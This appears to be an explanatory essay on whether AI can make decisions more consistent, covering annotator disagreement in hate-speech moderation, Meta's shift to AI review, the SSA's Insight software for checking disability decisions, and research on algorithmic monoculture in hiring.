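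Meta did have reason to be careful, because ethnic hate speech had contributed to the post-election violence that killed 1,200 people in Kenya in 2008. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely less on automation against hateful conduct, but it kept automatic removal in Kenya ahead of the 2027 elections. Kenyans were therefore subject to the same rule as everyone else but stricter enforcement, much as Lacasse got a heavier sentence because drunk driving was common in his region. The Board understood this choice but warned that automatic removal can take down too much.

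### Six votes to four

Suppose ten annotators label a post that contains a slang word. Six call it hateful, but the other four, who all belong to the group whose slang it is, say it isn't. Many datasets would keep only the majority label, "hateful". A classifier trained on that label learns the same thing from this post as from one that all ten found hateful. Anyone who tests the classifier against the majority label will mark it wrong if it agrees with the four. AI developers face a similar problem when they combine people's preferences into a reward model, which scores an AI model's answers.

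The label also depends on which annotators the company asks. Most projects use only three to five per item. If the company had picked three of these ten at random, the majority would have said "hateful" two times in three. If the group instead makes up a tenth of a large pool of annotators, and everyone outside it misreads the word, a majority of three random annotators will choose "hateful" about 97 per cent of the time.

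A six-to-four vote that a post is hateful doesn't explain why people disagreed. The four may know that a word in the post is a friendly greeting, in which case the six have made a factual mistake. Or all ten may understand the word, and the four may think that a crude joke falls short of hate. That is a disagreement about where to draw the line, and a policy may leave room for both views. The four may also be prejudiced against the people the post insults.

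People often seem to disagree about where to draw the line. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of posts that annotators sorted into categories including "hateful" and "offensive". In this collection, 42.6 per cent of all disagreement was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. A classifier trained on the majority labels was right about 80 per cent of the time when annotators had agreed and about 58 per cent of the time when they had not.

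### Keeping the disagreement

One alternative is a *soft label*, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer. The slang post would get 0.6 for "hateful" instead of a yes. This preserves the disagreement, but a platform that removes everything above 0.5 will still remove the post. In the HateXplain experiments, a model trained on soft labels had the same trouble with disputed posts as the majority-vote model, and one that predicted each annotator separately had an even larger accuracy gap. These results are weaker evidence against the two methods if accuracy meant agreement with the majority label, as it usually does, because that test penalises a model for representing the minority.

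Researchers can also collect many more ratings. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had people rate the safety of conversations with a chatbot. After excluding careless raters, they had one set of 350 conversations that the same 104 people in the United States had all rated. A second set of 990 conversations had about 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India. The data include each rater's gender, age group and other characteristics, so a researcher can check whether a disagreement follows group lines or is scattered, which would not be possible with three anonymous votes. *SimBench* (2025) used the larger set to test whether language models can simulate how groups of people answer. A platform that replaced missing annotators with such simulations would still need real annotators to check them.

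Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, went further and let the person running the system choose whose judgments count. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a model on each annotator's own labels, so that it can predict how that person would rate a new post.
2. Choose the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women, with equal numbers from four ethnic groups.
3. Draw annotators who fit that description, predict their ratings and average them.
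4. Repeat this with many juries and take the median of the averages.

If the users of the slang word held seven of twelve seats, the predicted majority would probably find the post harmless. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's labels implied, and changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The method also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

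The 14 per cent of decisions that changed did not necessarily improve. Jury learning requires someone to choose openly whose views count, but it provides no basis for deciding whom to choose. A community that despises a minority could fill the jury with people who share that view.

More recent work has found limits to all these methods. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of each dialect label them for sexism. Training on soft labels brought models closer to the annotators on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Neither soft labels nor separate predictions for each annotator reliably identified which comments people would dispute. This is a problem for a platform that hopes to let software decide the clear cases and send the disputed ones to local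 reviewers.

Bazaid and Zubiaga also had to decide who counted as local. At first they accepted anyone who lived in the country, but some residents gave markedly different labels, so they then required annotators to be nationals who were born in the country and still lived there. That requirement makes sense for a study of how a national community judges sexism, but it excludes migrants in Saudi Arabia, who read Saudi comments too. In the final study, two men and one woman, all aged between 20 and 31, represented each country.

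### Equally accurate models that disagree

Moderation software also introduces disagreements of its own. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same language model 40 times on the same examples of toxic speech, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as an existing model. On 34 per cent of test posts, at least two of these versions gave opposite answers. In a second experiment, with 16 versions of another model, the figure was 24 per cent.

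Two versions picked at random disagreed on only 8.3 per cent of posts, and when versions conflicted, they typically split about 86 to 14. Gomez and colleagues therefore exaggerate the problem when they compare it to a judge who flips a coin in a third of her cases. The test posts were also unusually hard. The existing model scored 83 per cent on one of the four main datasets but only 58 to 68 per cent on the others, so the versions might agree more often on everyday posts. Even so, some versions gave opposite answers about posts on which human annotators had been unanimous. Conflicts were also more common for some targets. In the first experiment, they affected about 35 per cent of posts attacking LGBTQ people and 30 per cent of those attacking women or men.

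A platform normally uses one version of its moderation system, which will usually treat identical posts the same way, so users never see that equally good versions disagree. The company chose arbitrarily when it picked that version over an equally good one, and comparing the platform's decisions with one another would not reveal this.

Companies that buy moderation software face bigger differences between systems. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial English sentences, made by applying the same phrases to 125 groups. Some sentences were friendly apart from a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people." When the slur was against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave hate scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation system gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. For friendly sentences about white nationalists,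 Mistral's moderation system gave scores above 0.99 and OpenAI's gave scores of about 0.02.

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's system seemed to flag anything above 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.629. If a sentence scored 0.5 on both, only OpenAI's would flag it as hate speech. But gaps as wide as those for white nationalists would remain at either threshold. The models are now old, and current ones may agree more.

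Some of these differences are reasonable policy choices. One platform may decide to remove praise for white nationalists, while another may judge only the words in the sentence. But a small platform that buys a moderation system also gets its policy, and Fasching and Lelkes found that developers document their thresholds poorly, so the platform may enforce a rule that nobody there chose.

### Reclaimed words and other languages

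Meta's policy allows people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way if their intention is clear. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts that Meta removed anyway. In Ecuador, a user affectionately called a friend "cholo", a word that others have used to demean indigenous and mixed-race people. In India, a user told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary. "Chamar" has long been an insult to Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system, but many Dalits now use it with pride. The other posts came from a Greek podcast with two drag queens, a Turkish speaker in Berlin and an American rap battle. Meta restored all five once the Board took up the appeals.

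All five posts complied with the global rule. Meta had applied it wrongly, so these cases don't support giving each country its own rule. They also can't show how common such mistakes are, because the Board picked them from a much larger number of appeals. Only one of the five was in English, and the Board suspects that moderation is less accurate in other languages. In 2024 it asked Meta to publish accuracy figures that are comparable across languages. Meta has since built a new measurement system but had not shared the data by June 2026.

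Sometimes the reviewer can't see the relevant facts. In a case about a set of images, the Oversight Board found that Meta had removed content with no slur in it because the slur appeared in other images in the set. In an earlier case, the review software had not shown moderators the full set. This is a simple example of an unrecorded difference, and Meta could fix it by changing what reviewers see on the screen.

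A company can write exceptions to its platform's standard into a language model's prompt, which should make them easier to apply, but the model may still misjudge posts. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language model systems on 300 posts containing three slurs, with each post judged by at least five people from the relevant community. None of the systems reliably agreed with these people, and all did worst on words that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

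The annotators were told to suppose that the writer belonged to the group, but a system that sees only the text often can't know this. The same sentence can be affectionate from one writer and an attack from another. A platform may therefore be right to treat two identical comments differently, even though a tool that looks for inconsistent decisions would flag that pair first.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that fully automated moderation on Twitter would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate speech in every language it examined. Models did particularly badly in non-European languages. They also did worse in English than in several other European languages, so more training data does not guarantee better results. Translating everything into English first does not solve the problem either, since *From Native Memes to Global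 Moderation* (2026) concludes that machine translation removes context that models need to recognise hateful memes.

Researchers can test for this kind of failure directly. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) pairs English posts with versions that mix Tamil and English and stay as close in meaning as possible. If a system removes only one version, the difference in treatment has no basis in the policy.

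Platforms could also give the software the local knowledge it lacks. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes a system that looks up relevant material in a collection supplied by minority communities before it comments on a post. The rule stays the same, but the model has more of the facts needed to apply it. In an earlier decision on slurs, the Oversight Board argued that Meta can't write good lists or guidance without regular advice from the targeted minorities in each country.

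### Meta hands over the reviewing

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online and could adapt to regional slang and code words. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta said AI would help it apply human judgment "more consistently".

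By June, language models had quickly taken over about half of the requests that Meta's human reviewers previously handled, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that Meta aimed to automate more than 90 per cent of reviews for some kinds of content by year's end. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that the company had also replaced Google's Gemini with its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions.

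If moderators had removed every comment that contained "tugeges", a model trained on their decisions would learn to do the same, and taking the word off a list in July would not by itself change the model's behavior. A language model given the current list in its prompt would be easier to correct.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's reply that its latest AI systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10 per cent more violations.

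Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 900 decisions in English and 100 in a smaller language, and get 10 per cent wrong in each, making 100 mistakes in total. An AI system that gets 7 per cent wrong in English (63 mistakes) and 24 per cent wrong in the smaller language (24 mistakes) would cut the total by 13 per cent, to 87, but more than double the mistakes in the smaller language. Meta's average also depends on what the company counts as a mistake. If it checks decisions against its own lists, it would have counted the removal of the Kenyan comment as correct.

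### One rule or many

The best reason for a single rule is that local majorities can be hostile to minorities. If Meta let each place decide what counts as hateful, people who look down on Dalits could have a large say in what users may call Dalits. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that past moderation failures in poorer countries let online abuse turn into persecution offline, and that cuts to Meta's safety staff will make this more likely. On this view, people at risk need Meta to enforce its rules firmly wherever they live.

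A single rule is also easier to predict, especially when posts cross borders. The video from Berlin was in Turkish, so people in either Germany or Turkey might watch it. If the two countries had different rules, Meta would have to decide which applied, as Chinese courts must when a man steals in two provinces. Users would then need to know the rules of every place where somebody might watch their videos.

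The argument for local rules is that judging an insult requires knowing how people use the words. But local rules can bring in local censorship, because the body that claims to speak for a country is often its government. In Kenya, the state's cohesion commission warned in 2024 against using "tugeges" to describe people with different political views, though it didn't call for a ban. A coalition of civil society groups defended the word's use in political debate. If Meta had simply deferred to the authorities, it might have taken longer to restore a critical comment.

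Many of these cases become easier if platforms accept that a word's meaning varies by place but apply one rule everywhere to how people may use it. Kenyans can explain what "tugeges" means, and Dalits can explain "chamar", without deciding whether ethnic or caste abuse is acceptable. Platforms can then use local knowledge to apply the global rule, and minorities keep its protection.

This doesn't work when people understand the words and disagree about the standard. In the Arabic study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra flagged far more religious advice about women's modesty than the annotators did, and it still over-flagged such advice when given their definition of sexism. Someone could think the model was right and the annotators had grown used to sexism. Others would say an American company's software was treating ordinary religious advice as abuse. Human rights courts can handle some such conflicts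 by leaving countries a margin of appreciation, but a country has institutions with authority to set its rules, while neither the three annotators nor Meta's engineers have such authority over what Saudi women read.

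## Should public agencies use AI to make officials decide alike?

Government agencies have the authority that Meta's engineers lack. Legislatures set them up to decide who gets a pension, a visa or a carer, and let them write detailed policies for their staff. Courts mostly have to wait for someone to appeal, but an agency can choose which decisions to review, retrain the officials who made them and rewrite confusing policies.

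Agencies also decide a great many cases. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) processed 2.3 million claims for disability benefits in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*, and no manager could read more than a tiny share of them.

Officials still need judgment to apply a policy. Some questions in a disability claim are easy, such as whether the claimant already has a well-paid job. Others are harder, such as how long someone with a bad back can stand, which an official has to work out from medical records that can exceed 1,000 pages. Two careful officials can disagree about that, but the law doesn't leave the decision to their discretion. It entitles everyone who meets the definition of disability to benefits. If one official grants a claim and another would have refused it on the same evidence,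 one of them is wrong, even if nobody can prove which.

### How much depends on the official?

*Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) compared US asylum officials in the same office who had each decided many claims by people from the same country. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68 per cent. In Miami's immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance of being granted asylum with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another.

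Comparing judges on the same court is more informative than comparing whole courts, if the court assigns cases at random. TRAC, a research group that collects US government records, points out that courts hear applicants of different nationalities and that some places have few immigration lawyers. Its *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* (2016) found that the choice of judge could change a typical applicant's chances of asylum by more than 56 percentage points. That is the most the choice could matter, so two judges picked at random would usually differ by less. The average disparity had grown by 27 per cent in six years.

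Taylor called these findings "deja vu" in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* because other agencies had already struggled with such disparities. Disability benefits are the best-documented example. If the SSA refuses a claim, the claimant can ask for a hearing before one of the agency's administrative law judges. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in *Social Security Disability* (2017) that a typical claimant's chance of success could differ by as much as 46 percentage points between judges, after accounting for differences between claimants and hearing offices.

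Approval rates still vary widely between judges. Chronicle Legal, a company that tabulates the SSA's data, counted 1,000 judges with at least 50 decisions in the year to July 2026. The average approval rate was 57.6 per cent, but 281 judges approved fewer than half of their cases and 208 approved more than 70 per cent. These rates are not adjusted for differences between claimants, which explain some of the variation. Chance explains little of it for judges with many cases. If every judge had a 57.6 per cent chance of approving each case, about one in 250 of those who decided 300 cases would approve fewer than half.

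Social Security Administration officials told the Government Accountability Office that such variation was unsurprising because appeals are complex and judges have discretion. Complexity explains why judges disagree, but discretion does less to justify the disagreement when the claimant is legally entitled to the right answer.

### Why officials need discretion, and what it can hide

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that written policy only partly determines what the public gets. Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have too many cases, too little time and conflicting goals. They cope by developing routines, which become the policy that people experience. Lipsky thought that agencies could not eliminate workers' discretion, because people's lives are too varied for rules to cover.

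*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the SSA's own appeals staff found a milder version of the same thing. The staff concluded that nearly all the errors in judges' decisions were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable result. Some discretion also protects people whom a routine would fail. A homeless man without health insurance, for example, may have almost no medical records. A rule that refused everyone with few medical records would be consistent, but it would refuse many disabled people.

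But an official who can make allowances for a homeless man can also reserve them for people she likes. Lipsky himself saw that front-line workers favour clients who seem deserving or likely to succeed. In the asylum study, Schoenholtz and colleagues report that an applicant's chances depended strongly on the judge's gender and previous career. That doesn't prove prejudice, but a judge's gender and career have no bearing on whether an applicant faces persecution.

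Software might make prejudice easier to find. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), by a task force on AI in disability benefits, quotes researchers who call human decision-making the ultimate "black box" and think algorithms could work like a Geiger counter for discrimination. But the Social Security Administration has not collected data on claimants' race for decades, so if judges treated Black claimants more harshly, it would be hard to tell from the agency's records.

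### What Insight looks for

The SSA's Insight software checks the reasons in a disability decision. Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney with an interest in computer science, proposed it in 2015. It works as follows:

1. The software extracts the findings and reasoning from the text of a decision. This is easier than it sounds, because the SSA's templates put the findings in a fixed order.
2. It retrieves facts about the claimant from the agency's records, such as her date of birth and earlier claims.
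3. It uses fixed rules and machine learning to look for about 30 kinds of quality problem, mostly contradictions within the decision and departures from policy.
4. It shows the user an alert for each possible problem, with links to the relevant policy.

For example, some SSA rules apply only to claimants of a certain age. If a decision cites one of these rules, Insight can check it against the claimant's date of birth.

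At the hearing stage, the people who draft and review a decision can see Insight's alerts before the judge issues it. At the appeal stage, analysts use Insight to examine decisions that judges have already issued. The software doesn't recommend an outcome or a way to fix the problem, and users see an on-screen reminder that an alert is only a starting point. Some Chinese judges must explain to a superior why they ignored an alert, but Glaze and colleagues describe no such requirement for Insight users.

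### Fewer returned cases, but no answer on appeals

The SSA made Insight available to all its appeals analysts in August 2017 and studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months. *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports that analysts who used Insight found 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't, and took 4.7 fewer days. Superiors returned 12.6 per cent of users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5 per cent of non-users' cases.

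These figures are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use the software. More careful analysts may have been more likely to use it, and they might have had fewer cases returned anyway. An error count can also rise because the software flags trivial points. A second SSA study examined two kinds of alert and found them correct more than 86 per cent of the time. When the auditors surveyed people with access to Insight, about three quarters of those who had used it found it valuable, but 71 of the 274 commented that the alerts were inaccurate or needed improvement.

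There is less evidence about hearings. The SSA hoped that Insight would reduce the number of decisions that its Appeals Council sent back to judges. The auditors could not tell whether it had, because the agency had tracked too little during the rollout. The SSA's policy office also had not checked whether the alerts matched the agency's policies. If an alert misstated a policy, Insight could have caused the same error in thousands of decisions.

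The hearing offices at first required staff to use Insight only for decisions that fully favoured the claimant, with plans to extend the requirement to refusals. Until then, mistaken approvals were more likely to be checked again than mistaken refusals, although wrongly refusing a disabled person is at least as serious an error.

Glaze and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy were still limited. They did so even though Glaze created the software and another co-author, Gerald Ray, helped run the office that developed it. In April 2025, the National Academy of Social Insurance described Insight as being in use for both hearings and appeals. The SSA is also extending the idea to other systems. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, an active project that began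 in October 2024 aims to flag possible problems in the reasoning behind disability determinations.

The Social Security Administration says in *Super intelligence at Social Security* that it plans to expand its use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The agency also reported in its *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) that judges were completing nearly 20 per cent more cases a day, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of their decisions.

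### A missing reason or an unusual result

Imagine that Rosa, a 52-year-old warehouse worker with a back injury, claims disability benefits. A judge drafts a decision in her favour. It says she can't sit for more than an hour, but doesn't mention a doctor who thought she could sit for six.

A deviation alert might warn the judge that only 30 per cent of similar claims succeed. The alert doesn't identify any error in her decision, and the easiest way for her to clear it is to refuse Rosa's claim.

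A tool that checks reasons would instead flag that the draft doesn't discuss the doctor's opinion. The judge can go back to the file, where she may find that the doctor examined Rosa before the injury. She then adds a sentence explaining this, and Rosa still gets her benefits. Or she may realize that she overlooked the opinion and needs to reconsider. Either way, Rosa or an appeals analyst can read the explanation and dispute it.

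The SSA seems to have recognised the danger of showing judges a likely outcome. Its appeals office built a model that estimated each claimant's chance of getting benefits, but hid the estimates from the people deciding the cases to avoid prejudicing them. The office used the estimates only to move likely approvals up the queue. The model classed about 10 per cent of cases as likely approvals, when the usual rate of fully favourable decisions was around 3 per cent. Because the model only changed the order of cases, its mistakes delayed some claims but didn't decide them.

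A judge who approves 20 per cent of claims and one who approves 90 per cent can both write complete, well-organised decisions, so checking their reasons with Insight could reduce errors without narrowing the 46-point gap between judges. That gap shrank by five points between 2007 and 2015, before Insight existed. A prejudiced judge can also write a complete, well-organised decision, and software may even help her fix omissions that would have revealed her prejudice.

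Outcome figures are still useful to an agency's managers if they treat an unusual approval rate as a reason to read files. Suppose a judge approves 95 per cent of claims. The agency could take 40 of her files at random and have other judges decide them without seeing her decisions. If they also approve about 38, she probably just has stronger cases. If they approve 24, somebody should compare the reasons in the 14 that only she approved. The SSA already does something less direct. It maps which errors are most common in which offices, and uses the results to choose decisions for review, plan training and clarify policies.

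Telling the judge to approve fewer claims would be much cruder, because she could reach the average by refusing people who qualify. Schoenholtz and colleagues favor better training and stronger, more independent appeals rather than quotas for asylum officials.

### When is a postcode lottery unfair?

This assumes the agency has one policy. Many public services deliberately have several, and people in Britain often complain of a "postcode lottery" when the help they get depends on where they live.

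Scotland's parliament made help at home with washing and dressing free for people aged 65 and over in 2002 and later extended this to younger adults. In England, councils can charge people who have enough money to pay. A woman with savings in Berwick, on the English side of the border, may therefore pay for care that her sister gets free a few miles away in Eyemouth. The sisters have the same needs, but the difference comes from a local rule. Scottish voters chose that rule and pay for it through taxes or reduced spending on other services, and English voters could elect a government that introduced the same rule.

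The complaint is much stronger about NHS continuing healthcare, which pays the full cost of care for people in England whose main need is for health care. One national framework sets the test, and unelected local health bodies apply it. The National Audit Office found in 2017 that the number of people who qualified ranged from 28 to 356 per 50,000 residents, depending on the area. Differences in how many old and sick people live in each area will explain part of this range. Any remaining variation can't be the result of local democracy, because nobody gave these bodies authority to set a stricter test.

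English councils' care services fall in between. Since 2015, national law has set a minimum standard, and councils may help more people but not fewer. If one council's voters choose to be more generous, the difference is legitimate. It is less legitimate if a neighbouring council wants to do the same but can't afford to. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in local tax brings in £3 million in a rich district and £1 million in a poor one of the same size. Voters in both may want the same service, but those in the poor district would have to raise their tax three times as much to get it. National government could fix this by sharing money more evenly, but software that checks social workers' decisions would not help.

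Even a legitimate local choice can justify only differences between councils. Under the national test, a person must be unable to manage at least two of ten everyday things, such as eating and keeping clean, and this must have a significant effect on her wellbeing. Two social workers in the same council may disagree about what is "significant", and an elected council's policy doesn't excuse that. A tool could usefully flag an assessment that skips one of the ten things. A tool that compared results with the national average would mostly flag the generous councils. The same problem with the comparison group arises for Chinese provinces.

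### Thirty-eight tools without a public evaluation

British agencies and courts are adopting AI faster than anyone is publishing evidence about it. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), a review of evidence on administrative, civil and family justice, identified 45 tools in use or in development and found public evaluations for a small minority. *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*, from St John's College, Cambridge, puts the number at seven.

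Some of the 38 may work well, and their owners may have tested them privately, but a claimant who loses her case can't rely on a test she has never seen. Many of the 38 do routine internal work unrelated to making decisions consistent. Holli Sargeant, who carried out the review, adds in her policy brief of the same title that judges, practitioners and people without lawyers increasingly use general tools such as ChatGPT and Claude informally. Agencies can't evaluate software if they don't know their staff are using it.

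Agencies have less excuse than courts for this lack of evidence, because they control how their staff work. The SSA introduced Insight at five hearing sites before the rest. If it had chosen those sites at random and recorded how many of their decisions were sent back on appeal, it could have answered the question the auditors could not. It could also have given the same files to judges with and without Insight, to see whether the software made their decisions more alike or only made their written reasons look more alike.

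## Is one shared algorithm worse than many differing decision-makers?

If many agencies buy the same software, or their staff ask the same chatbot, their decisions will become more alike even if nobody orders it. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers in a field rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's whole crop if every farmer plants the same variety. Most research on algorithmic monoculture concerns hiring, and not all of it applies to courts.

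### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

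Suppose Asha would be worth £20,000 to either firm, Bruno £10,000 and Cal nothing. Each recruiter makes random errors, and every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. A recruiter then gets the whole order right 38 per cent of the time. The algorithm is slightly better, because each wrong pair divides a ranking's probability by 2.15 instead of 2, and it gets the order right 41 per cent of the time. On average, a firm can expect to gain:

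| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | £12,415 | £12,305 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | £12,721 | £12,330 |

Each firm gains more by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets £12,330, which is £85 less than if both had kept their recruiters. This is because the firm that hires second has to take the next name on a list that may be wrong, whereas a separate recruiter would give a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates. Asha, the best candidate, ends up without a job 12.9 per cent of the time if the firms share the algorithm and 11.6 per cent if they use recruiters.

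The loss in this example is under 1 per cent, and the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also modest. In one, the firms lose about 4 per cent by sharing an algorithm. A much better algorithm would benefit everyone. If each wrong pair divided the probability by 2.3, for example, both firms would do better with the algorithm than with their recruiters.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that in a more general version of the model, firms that choose freely between shared and private advice will always get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. They call this "rather reassuring", though the proof assumes that advisers rank any two candidates correctly more often than not. The guarantee weakens as the advice becomes more biased.

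### Rejected everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman are more concerned about the people an algorithm rejects. Suppose an employer's software turns down graduates of one college because a few did badly in its training data. In 2022, Creel and Hellman argued that this arbitrary rule does not in itself wrong the graduates. The employer may be missing good workers, but she has no duty to applicants to run her business efficiently. She would wrong them if, for example, she discriminated by race or broke a promise about how she would choose.

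Creel and Hellman argued that an arbitrary hiring rule becomes a serious matter when most employers use the same software, or when rival products learn from the same data. Applicants it rejects may then be unable to find work anywhere. Excluding people from such an important part of life needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that serves employers well may not be justified if it excludes someone from nearly every job. Creel and Hellman would therefore make the decisions less uniform, for instance by having the software choose at random among several equally accurate models each time someone applies.

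*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this kind of exclusion by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three systems each fail 10 per cent of people, the expected share is 0.1 per cent. If all three actually fail 2 per cent, the score is 20. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data generally raised the score. Building them on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, and in tests with images, models trained from scratch shared the most failures.

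*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) reports shared failures in commercial products too. In one test of speech recognition, three companies' systems got 22, 26 and 47 per cent of recordings wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 per cent of recordings, but they did so on 12.9 per cent. Human experts can also share mistakes. When dermatologists and AI models assessed the same skin images, the dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped more than the models' did.

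*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. It covers 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used software from one company, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. The software recommended against 42 per cent of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got ten negative recommendations. As a rough comparison, if ten independent screens each rejected 42 per cent of applicants, all ten would reject only about one person in 6,000.

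### How much agreement is too much?

Ten employers may also have the same good reason to reject someone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show how much measurements of monoculture depend on what researchers expect from independent decision-makers.

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they should agree on 68 per cent of the questions, since both will be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60 per cent of the hard ones right. They will then agree on 76 per cent of all questions, even if their errors on the hard ones are independent.

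Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 questions. After they accounted for some questions being harder than others, much of the apparent monoculture disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But researchers judge a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, questions that those models got wrong together looked hard, so the models seemed almost independent. The agreement between them reappeared when Jo and colleagues included other companies' models.

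A flexible enough baseline can make any amount of agreement look expected. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers justify their baseline, try several, and investigate any differences in the results. Toups and colleagues had defended a simple baseline that ignores difficulty, arguing that a case can be hard for software but easy for a person.

The same problem affects the hiring figures. If the people with ten rejections were weaker candidates for all ten jobs, ten separate recruiters might have rejected many of them too. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict how well people do at work, so we cannot tell from their data how many of the rejections were mistakes.

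### A defence of monoculture

Raghavan, who helped develop the 2021 model, now thinks critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider three objections, about exclusion, agency and information.

They answer Creel and Hellman on exclusion by pointing out that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms choose people. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, 10 will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A candidate rejected by one firm also won't necessarily be rejected by all of them, because the runner-up at one firm may be the best candidate left for the next.

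A shared algorithm could still exclude a whole ethnic group by ranking it at the bottom. If every available algorithm did this to some group, firms that used different ones might at least hire someone from each group. But Hedden and Raghavan argue that if no algorithm is that biased, a single algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, while a mixture could do so by accident. A candidate whom every firm ranks second may get no job if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that either set of assumptions is clearly more realistic, and add that bias may be easier to find in one algorithm than in ninety.

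Critics might also worry that a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can do this too. Suppose two firms are each hiring one person. One ranks Asha first, Bruno second and Cal third, and the other ranks them in the opposite order, so Asha and Cal get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Bruno misses out again. If the firms shared one ranking, he would get a job in any year he wasn't ranked last.

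This shows that having different decision-makers doesn't guarantee that everyone gets a job at some point, but it doesn't show how often each system leaves out the same people. Repeated exclusion matters even if the number of jobs is fixed, because one year of unemployment for each of ten people is probably less harmful than ten years for one person.

Considerations of agency count both for and against a shared algorithm. If one firm rejects an applicant, she can improve her application and try another, but this may be pointless if all firms share her score. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and experience. But pymetrics kept most of an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them when she applied elsewhere, so she had little chance to improve her score during that time. Using a variety of algorithms, however, rewards people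 who send many applications, and these people tend to be richer.

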